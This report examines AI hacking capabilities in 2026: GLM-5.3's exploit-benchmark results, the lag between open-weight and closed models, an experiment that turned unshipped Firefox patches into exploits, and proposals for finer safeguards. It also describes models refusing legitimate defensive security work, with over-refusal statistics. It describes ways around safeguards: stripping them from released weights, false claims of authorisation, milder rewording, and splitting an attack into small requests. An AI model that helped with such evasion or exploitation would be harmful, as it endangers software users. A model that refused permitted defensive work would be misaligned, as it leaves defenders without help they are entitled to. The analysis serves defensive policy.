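Once people have a model's weights, they can remove its safeguards. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used GLM-5.3. The safety work therefore mainly affects people who use the model as supplied, including customers of companies that host it. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* notes that the licence requires some large hosting companies to pass a security review by Z.ai. This gives Z.ai some influence over respectable hosts, but criminals can ignore the requirement and run the model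 on a rented server.

The model's safeguards may not prevent much misuse even if nobody modifies them. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's CAISI, found that the previous model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose but never refused during ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no malicious purpose.

### What the scores measure

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's results on three hacking tests. The model matched the best American models at finding flaws but was well behind them at exploiting flaws.

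| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws in source code and confirming them by triggering an error | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | How far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym | How many of 869 exploit-writing tasks a model completes in six hours | 130 | 247 |

Z.ai's table labels the last column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but eWeek and DeepLearning.AI attribute its scores to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters. The scores are probably from Mythos 5, because Fable 5's filters would have sent most of these tasks to Opus 4.8, which scored far lower on the exploit tests.

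The CyberGym result is effectively a tie. The lead of 0.7 percentage points is about ten of the test's 1,507 tasks, and Z.ai ran the test only once.

ExploitBench gives a model a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it. The model earns credit for up to 16 milestones on each flaw, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% therefore doesn't mean it completed 54.4% of the exploits. noze's *GLM-5.3* points out that models often reach a milestone through a different flaw from the intended one. The share of milestones reached through the intended flaw ranged from 36.4% to 83.1%, depending on the model. This makes the test a poor measure of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, though an attacker could use either one.

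The ExploitGym tasks cover ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Z.ai adjusted the six-hour limit for how fast each model normally produces text, so somebody running GLM-5.3 on slower hardware would need longer. With a two-hour limit, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Mythos 5 solved 181. With the extra four hours, GLM-5.3 solved 25 more and Mythos 5 solved 66 more, so an attacker couldn't close the gap just by running the weaker model for longer.

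Anthropic has tested GLM-5.3 too. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Both companies had reasons to want a high score for GLM-5.3, since Z.ai was selling it and Anthropic was warning about it. CAISI's figures give the score some independent support. CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, close to what Z.ai reports for GLM-5.3. But it scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, slightly below Z.ai's 24.4%, so Z.ai's way of running the test may inflate scores a little.

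In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. By this test, an open-weight model reached a comparable level in about three months.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of skill and an open-weight model matching it. In July, the UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking at four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

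AISI gave GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, exploiting websites and breaking codes. The easiest needed only a general technical background, and the hardest more than ten years' security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble keeping a long plan going. Nobody was defending the network, so a real one would have been harder to attack. But AISI made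 no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

CAISI combined several security benchmarks into a single scale and found GLM-5.2's hacking skill similar to that of Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of about four months. It still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives the longest recent estimate of the lag between open and closed models. It found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

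| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models with similar scores | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| US government scale | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI's index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

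The estimates differ partly because the tests measure different skills. GLM-5.2 was closer to the closed models on short tasks than on a long attack. The lag in hacking also differs from the lag in general capability, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, puts at four months since January 2026.

Epoch AI's estimate also depends on the date it counted from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare GLM-5.3 with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that Epoch AI counted back from October to March or April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after that announcement, so on this reading the estimate is consistent with Anthropic's test and falls within AISI's range. If Epoch AI counted from GLM-5.3's release instead, the model only matches closed ones from January or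 February. Either way, the lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out and grows until the next one is released, because closed models keep improving.

These figures don't show how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed ones. AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking skill it has seen, and warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Anthropic's test suggests that GLM-5.3 has repeated Mythos Preview's jump, at least in exploiting one piece of software.

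### What a five-month head start is worth

AISI calls the lag a preparation time for defenders. How much they gain from it depends on how quickly patches reach users.

Suppose a closed model finds 200 flaws a month for five months, and then an open-weight model comes out that can find all 1,000. Suppose also that a patch for each flaw reaches users' machines a month after the flaw is found. When the open-weight model comes out, users are protected from the 800 flaws found in the first four months. If patches take three months, users are protected from only the 400 found in the first two months. If patches take nine months, users are protected from none of them.

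| Time for a patch to reach users | Closed with a 4-month lag | Closed with a 5-month lag | Closed with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 75% | 80% | 86% |
| 3 months | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| 9 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The difference between AISI's lowest and highest estimates matters most for patches that take about three months. It matters little for fast patches and not at all for equipment that takes nine months to update.

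Faster patching also helps more than a longer lag. With a five-month lag and three-month patches, delaying the open-weight model by another month would raise the share from 40% to 50%, while getting patches out a month faster would raise it to 60%.

The result depends on when defenders find the flaws. If they found all 1,000 on the first day, patches that take one or three months would arrive in time for every flaw, but patches that take nine months would still be too late. So early access to a model helps defenders most if they search at the start.

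One month is realistic for well-managed office computers. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* says Microsoft's automatic service takes seven days to deliver a patch to 90% of registered devices. But the example assumes that somebody writes every patch, which is optimistic given Glasswing's backlog. It also assumes that a flaw stays secret until an open-weight model can find it unaided, but a published patch can reveal it much sooner.

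### Firefox fixes that hadn't reached users

Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. In October, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could use the time in between, known as the patch gap.

*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and public information about the code. They told it to look for fixes that hadn't yet shipped, and it then worked without help. The task was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker.

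GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,000 per attack. The victim only had to load a web page containing the attack. The attacker could then steal saved passwords or the data that keeps the victim logged in to websites.

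A Russian account, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that the model took 12 to 48 hours to produce each attack. With the 19-day gap typical earlier in the year, an attacker who started immediately would have had more than two weeks to use it before anyone could protect themselves by updating.

The six successes were not fully independent. Three of the versions were minor updates of the other three. Each attack also had to escape the sandbox, the part of the browser that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and each time the model rediscovered the same previously unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Shipping known fixes faster wouldn't have closed it, because somebody had to find it first.

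Mythos Preview's eight Firefox exploits in June had cost roughly $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. The two results don't show which model is better, because the tests differed. GLM-5.3 could choose the most useful patches, while Mythos Preview had to work with the ones it was given. But GLM-5.3 attacked the whole browser, and the earlier test covered only the JavaScript engine. Within about four months, a downloadable model could do work that had recently seemed to require a frontier model.

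Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying to attack Chrome with GLM-5.3, but the model failed. Better-protected software can still be much more expensive to attack, although Epoch AI warns that a stronger model might succeed.

The study mainly gives defenders a reason to shorten the patch gap. Epoch AI also advises developers not to fix several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Hiding the source code may not help much, because Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks from 21 Windows patches without access to it.

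Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that to break in, an attacker with an exploit still has to set up a web page and get people to visit it. Criminals have plenty of experience doing this, so these steps probably offer less protection than the difficulty of writing the exploit once did.

### Are access limits "moot"?

In late June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats" and called on organisations to prepare.

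Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that governments could no longer keep these capabilities from attackers. Uren argued that ordinary hacking doesn't need a frontier model, and that open-weight models are already very useful for it and have ineffective guardrails that are easy to remove. Uren called trying to keep dangerous models from attackers "an unwinnable battle" and argued that governments should concentrate on improving security instead of on guardrails and export bans.

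Uren's main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies despite having little skill. The hacker told the models that the work was an authorised test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got past refusals by using milder wording. Both models are closed, so the case is stronger evidence of weak safeguards than of open-weight models making limits pointless. Uren adds that the hacker could now do the same with a model running on a local machine. If so, stricter limits on Opus 4.5 would achieve little today.

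For common hacking tasks, the argument is convincing. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. Limiting these tasks on a closed model mostly inconveniences defenders, who tend to follow the rules.

The argument was premature for the hardest work, exploiting flaws, because the best open-weight model in June was far behind Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 had narrowly beaten Claude models at detecting one common type of flaw, but Drew Dennison of the security firm Semgrep said of exploit writing in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, "Nothing open-weight is close to that." In August, GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench. Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders a few months, which helps only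 those who can repair software in that time.

Cost is a weaker argument against Uren. A full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which need roughly 750 gigabytes even at one byte each, so the model won't run on an ordinary desktop computer. That delays the future Uren describes, in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their desk. But an attacker can rent a server, and $1,000 for a Firefox exploit is well within a ransomware gang's budget.

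The best reply is that open-weight models are still less skilled at hacking. In October, a researcher using GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Hacktron's *php2shell* describes giving five models a working exploit for these flaws and asking each to adapt it to a different, isolated server. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3 got part of the way but hadn't succeeded after more than 20 hours, and the other two open-weight models failed at the first step.

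This was one task, but other results were similar. In July, the UK and US institutes tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. DeepLearning.AI reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20 flaws with their safeguards off. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or about five in every 41, though Anthropic may have run its test differently.

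Hacktron thinks this gap partly explains why criminals hadn't exploited the PHP flaws on a large scale by 26 October. Each website needs its own version of the attack, and the models best at adapting it have vetting and monitoring. Hacktron also notes that nearly all recent high-profile exploits came from researchers with access to frontier models. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because criminals, unlike researchers, don't publish their exploits.

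Lambert draws a different conclusion from the lack of a disaster. A few weeks before the PHP disclosure, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had been public in April, since GLM-5.3 was about as capable and little had changed. If that is right, restricting Mythos Preview was less necessary than Anthropic thought. But defenders had spent months patching with stronger models before GLM-5.3 arrived, so we can't infer from its release what would have happened in April. At the end of October, Lambert still largely believed the world would have been fine but was "nervous about it" after a run of serious disclosures that people had started calling Black October.

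OpenAI took the release more seriously. On 17 August, its president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open-weight models near the frontier in hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His warning fits the evidence on exploit writing, though OpenAI competes with Z.ai and its own models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier. The warning also means the value of OpenAI's access limits depends on what other companies release. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

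Open-weight models also help defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because the guardrails on American models had got in the way. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems which stop one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

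## Three research proposals for finer limits

The limits on models' hacking skills are often blunt. Fable's filters blocked a request to review code for security problems but allowed a request to fix the same code, and anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can remove its safeguards. Researchers have proposed more precise limits: matching skills to the defenders who need them, grading answers by what they would do, and training dual-use knowledge into parts of a model that the developer can remove.

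### Matching skills to defenders

Differential access means shaping who can use a model's hacking skills so that defenders gain more than attackers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, developed the idea in its June 2025 report *Asymmetry by Design*, ten months before Project Glasswing. The institute complained that developers considered how people could misuse a skill but seldom asked which defenders could use it safely. If developers withhold a skill from everyone, some attackers will still get it by stealing a model, building one or waiting for an open-weight version, and they will then face defenders who have never had it.

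IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* summarises three approaches:

- **Promote Access** suits lower-risk skills. The developer releases them widely and encourages defenders to adopt them.
- **Manage Access** suits medium-risk skills. The developer controls who gets them and gives priority to certain defenders.
- **Deny by Default** is for skills at the level of a state's hackers. Only a few selected defenders get them.

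To choose between them, a developer first rates the model in each area from 0 (no security skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state) and uses the highest score. The developer then sets a specific goal and rates possible recipients on maturity (how well an organisation can secure and use the tool) and criticality (how much other people depend on that organisation).

A developer might have a level 4 model, which writes exploits as well as an expert with ten years' experience, and want to reduce the number of flaws in widely used open-source software. Exploits help because they show maintainers which flaws to fix first. A company that makes an operating system scores high on both scales. An experienced independent researcher is less critical but mature enough to use the tool well. A small water company is critical but may have nobody to run the tool or protect the account, so it would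 do better getting help through a security firm.

The developer would probably choose Manage Access. The public model would refuse to write exploits. Researchers who pass an identity check could get a proof of concept, but not a plan for attacking a named target, and the developer would log what they do. Only the largest and most secure defenders would get the model with minimal safeguards.

If the model reached level 6, the developer could keep it in-house and offer simulated attacks as a service. A hospital would receive a list of its weaknesses without using the model. But it would have to let whoever ran the attacks into its systems. If that were an intelligence agency, the hospital might reasonably worry about what else the agency would do with the weaknesses it found.

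The procedure now gives developers reasons both to restrict exploit writing and to promote it. The model's score favors restriction, but the institute also says that developers may prefer to promote a skill once open models match it, and GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit test. A developer that restricts the skill will keep vetting people for something attackers can download, while one that promotes it will also help attackers who couldn't have got GLM-5.3 running themselves.

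The institute did not test the framework it proposed. It acknowledged that any level of access is hard to justify or calibrate without detailed models of who might attack and how. It also suggested that developers could agree to give major software makers 90 days with a new tool before wider release, whereas Google's previews of Gemini 4 lasted 13 days. The company programmes that followed show that a developer can vet users and sort them into tiers. The evidence on benefits is less encouraging, since most of the flaws Glasswing reported to open-source maintainers remained unpatched.

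### The call for a federal programme

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a 2026 memo for the institute, that company programmes focus too much on providing access. Critical defenders often lack the staff to turn a model into working defences. Hospitals and utilities can't install every patch because their systems must run all day, so they need help deciding which flaws matter. Cost is another obstacle, because Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. They also warn that every partner with access is a target for thieves, and that companies can't see the threats that intelligence agencies can.

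Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the White House to set up a task force to identify the federal systems and infrastructure most in need of these models. Officials would then negotiate agreements with developers so that priority agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators keep access as models improve. The agreements would cover cheaper models as well as the strongest ones. Agencies would also use AI to look for flaws in the software the government writes for itself, which no outside vendor is responsible for fixing. The government would also try automated penetration testing on its own networks, and might later offer it to utilities and local governments.

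CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* supports the emphasis on repair. It argues that using frontier models to find flaws helps defenders when they have trusted access, can quickly prioritise the flaws they find, and have an effective way to fix them. It also recommends that Congress fund work by defenders who can't afford it, such as open-source maintainers and local utilities.

A federal programme could reach defenders who have little commercial value to an AI company. But Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt would include intelligence agencies in the task force and have the NSA, which also breaks into networks, help lead the penetration testing. They call for protecting data about the flaws the programme finds but don't require agencies to report those flaws for repair.

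### Grading what an answer would do

Linder and colleagues propose grading the request without considering the user. They object to banning whole topics and to using catalogues of attack techniques to decide what to refuse.

One of the framework's examples compares two nearly identical requests about making software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Three standard models of how attacks work put both requests in the same class, because intruders use automatic start-up to keep their access to a machine. But Windows administrators set up start-up programs all the time. Doing so on the network device is rarer and takes more expertise, and the device's owner is less likely to notice an intruder's program there. The framework therefore grades the second request higher for risk and complexity.

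It grades every request on five dimensions. The table shows the grades for two requests, one to review and improve the settings that protect an organisation's domain name and email, and the other to collect credentials from cloud storage and then wipe the logs.

| Dimension | What it measures | Improve domain settings | Collect credentials, wipe logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would complete | None or almost none | Meaningful |
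| Offensive risk | The harm to expect if the user is an attacker | Medium | Medium |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer shows | 3 to 10 years' experience | 1 to 3 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Significant | Limited |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would ask | Quite uncommon | Low |

The two requests have the same risk grade, and honest users seldom make either. They differ most in how much of an attack the answer would carry out and how much it would help a defender. A filter that blocked everything technically advanced would block the safer request, because it needs more expertise, and allow the more dangerous one.

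The experts who graded the requests ignored any stated purpose, whether it was "I'm authorised to do this" or openly malicious. They judged risk as if the user were an attacker, and frequency as if the user were honest. The frequency grade still provides some evidence about intent, because a request that honest users almost never make is more likely to come from an attacker. Linder and colleagues treat this evidence as weak, since honest administrators also have rare jobs to do.

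Campbell and colleagues found a similar problem but recommended a different solution. The models in their study refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems (making them more secure) and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware. Campbell and colleagues attributed this to models reacting to words that resemble an attack, and called for safeguards that analyse intent. Grading by content might reduce these refusals without judging intent. For example, Linder and colleagues give the highest grade for defensive benefit to a request to configure and harden an organisation's security equipment.

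### From grades to refusals

Linder and colleagues estimate how useful an answer would be to attackers from how much it raises the chance of a successful attack and how much harm the attack would do. An answer may help with several attacks, so a developer can use the average or the worst case.

Suppose an answer raises the chance of a $10,000 theft by 50 percentage points, and the chance of a $10 million ransomware attack by one point. The expected damage is $5,000 from the theft and $100,000 from the ransomware. The average is $52,500 and the worst case is $100,000. The answer does far more to complete the theft, but its small contribution to the ransomware attack matters more. (The framework itself uses grades, not sums of money.)

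The estimate for defenders combines the benefit of an answer with how often honest users need it. The developer then writes a policy that weighs the risk against the defensive benefit. The strictest of three sample policies allows an answer only if the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would block both requests in the table, and Linder and colleagues say it would certainly block too much.

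The loosest sample policy has the opposite problem. It would let a model answer a request to stop a monitoring system from raising alerts about after-hours data transfers to certain addresses. An administrator might ask for this to silence false alarms during a nightly backup, but a thief could use it to hide the copying of company files. Careful grading makes the developer's choice explicit, but it doesn't show which of them is asking.

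In limited testing, security experts wrote harmless, dual-use and malicious requests, graded them, and looked for pairs that had the same grades but seemed to deserve different answers. They used these pairs to refine the dimensions until they found no more obvious counterexamples. Linder and colleagues didn't build an automatic grader or measure how many attacks a policy would stop and how many defenders it would turn away.

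An automatic grader would need to learn from consistent examples, which may be hard to get. The experts disagreed about how much expertise some tasks require, and considered their frequency grades highly subjective. Some published examples are graded "primary execution", which isn't one of the framework's categories. The specialists who graded proofs of concept for Saebo and colleagues also often disagreed.

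An attacker can also split the work into small requests, as GTG-1002 did. Each request would get a low grade for its contribution, so a model following the policy would answer it. Linder and colleagues accept that grading single requests isn't enough, and that developers also need to monitor requests in combination.

### Training knowledge into removable parts

A filter leaves the skill inside the model, where a jailbreak may reach it. A developer could avoid this by training a separate model for each group of users and leaving dangerous material out of the training data for some of them, but training a frontier model several times would be far too expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose producing all the versions in one training run. Most of the team works at AE Studio, and two are researchers from Anthropic.

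Their method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), changes pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. It works like this:

1. The developer sorts the training text into a large general collection and a small collection for each dual-use subject. Each layer of the model gets its usual processing block, called the core, plus a small module for each subject.
2. When the model trains on general text, the core learns from it. In a fifth of these batches, a randomly chosen module is also switched on, so that the core learns to work with or without the modules.
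3. When the model trains on a dual-use subject, such as cybersecurity, the core and the matching module process the text together. The module always learns from it, but the core learns from only about half of these batches. This concentrates the specialist knowledge in the module.
4. After training, the developer switches on the modules that a particular user may have and leaves the others off.

The proportions in steps 2 and 3 come from the main experiment, and a developer can adjust them. If the core learns from more of the specialist text, the model gets better at everything, including the subjects the developer wants to remove.

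### How GRAM compares with the alternatives

Data filtering leaves a subject out of the training text, so each version of the model needs its own training run. Model branching trains one general model on filtered text, then trains either a full copy of it or a small add-on called an adapter on each subject. Unlearning trains a model on everything, then tries to suppress a subject.

Roland and colleagues score a model on each subject by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on all the text. If the ordinary model first predicts the subject equally well after 60% of its training, the score is 0.60. With a good method, the model should score near 1 on the subjects kept and much lower on those removed. The researchers also retrained each model on a small sample of text about a removed subject to see whether the model relearned it.

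In their first experiment, small models learned from children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules.

| Method | General topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Branching, full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Branching, adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
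| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering in every column. A little retraining brought the topics removed by unlearning almost all the way back, which suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden them. The scores for removed topics may look high because much of predicting a story about aliens is predicting ordinary English. One test story began with a boy hearing a strange whirring noise outside his home. GRAM continued it with a small alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

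The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM and branching with adapters both came close to matching filtering. To produce five versions, filtering needed five times as much training as a single ordinary model, while GRAM and the adapters needed no extra training.

With several modules on at once, GRAM kept its skill in each subject, whereas the adapters interfered with one another. Switching each of four modules on or off can therefore give 16 different versions of the model from one training run.

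GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. In a test with 400-million-parameter models and half the labels removed, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects, while filtering and adapters both scored 0.85 (lower is better). Those two methods treated unlabelled text about dangerous subjects as general text. In GRAM, a module that has already begun to specialise seems to absorb much of the unlabelled text on its subject, though the researchers haven't confirmed this explanation. This could matter in practice, because nobody can label every discussion of hacking on the internet.

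### How far the results are from a frontier model

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training text for the larger models. Larger filtered models fell further behind ordinary models on the removed subjects but stayed close on the rest, and they were harder to retrain with a fixed amount of text. GRAM followed the same pattern. This is likely because a small model mostly learns general language, while a larger one learns more subject-specific knowledge that it can't get from other text.

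The evidence is thinnest for the largest models. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, and the 5-billion GRAM model did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept. They attribute this to a change in training procedure they hadn't fully adjusted for. GLM-5.3 has about 150 times as many parameters as their largest model.

For hacking, the choice of training text may be a bigger problem than model size. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, the cybersecurity module learned from 40 million tokens of research papers on security, networking and operating systems, while the core learned from 60 times as much ordinary computer code. A large model that codes as well as Mythos Preview might therefore find and exploit flaws even without the module. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous skill from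 a useful one when the two overlap heavily. They measured how well the models predicted text about security, but didn't test whether they could find a flaw or write an exploit.

They also didn't study what happens after pretraining, when developers train a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. GLM-5.3 made its gains in hacking at this stage, so a developer that separated the knowledge during pretraining could put the skill back by accident.

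### The user, the request or the weights

Differential access sets limits by user, content grading sets them by request, and GRAM builds them into the model's weights. Content grading does not depend on knowing what a user intends, so it must give the same answer to everyone who asks to silence the alerts. That answer will either help some thieves or hinder some administrators.

GRAM's restricted version would also work without any knowledge of intent, because nobody using it would have the module. But somebody would still have to choose who gets the fuller version. Differential access would lose only part of its basis, because a developer can check how well a company protects its accounts and how many people depend on its software without knowing what each employee wants. These checks work better for a maker of operating systems than for an independent researcher, who may have little to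 show except past work.

Of the three, only a limit in the weights could still work after open release. People who download a model can skip the identity check and switch off the request grader. They could also switch on GRAM's modules, so the developer would have to delete the dangerous ones before releasing the model. An attacker would then have to train the model on the missing subject.

Studies of data filtering suggest that restoring removed knowledge can take a lot of retraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that leaving viral proteins out of the training data made models worse at viral proteins without harming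 their other abilities, and that the effect was stronger in larger models. The paper still describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem. GRAM has faced a weaker test, with retraining on about half a million tokens per subject, repeated up to 200 times.

Both filtering studies concern biology, where a developer can leave material on viruses out of the training data with little harm to the model's other abilities. But hacking draws on ordinary programming, and an attacker who wanted to retrain a filtered model could collect published exploits and patches.

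A developer could publish a model without its cybersecurity module and offer the complete model to vetted users on its own servers. Attackers could then recover less from the published files, though a thief who stole the complete model would get everything. The restriction would also hinder defenders. If GLM-5.2 had been published without its security skills, Hugging Face would have needed a vetted account to investigate its July break-in.
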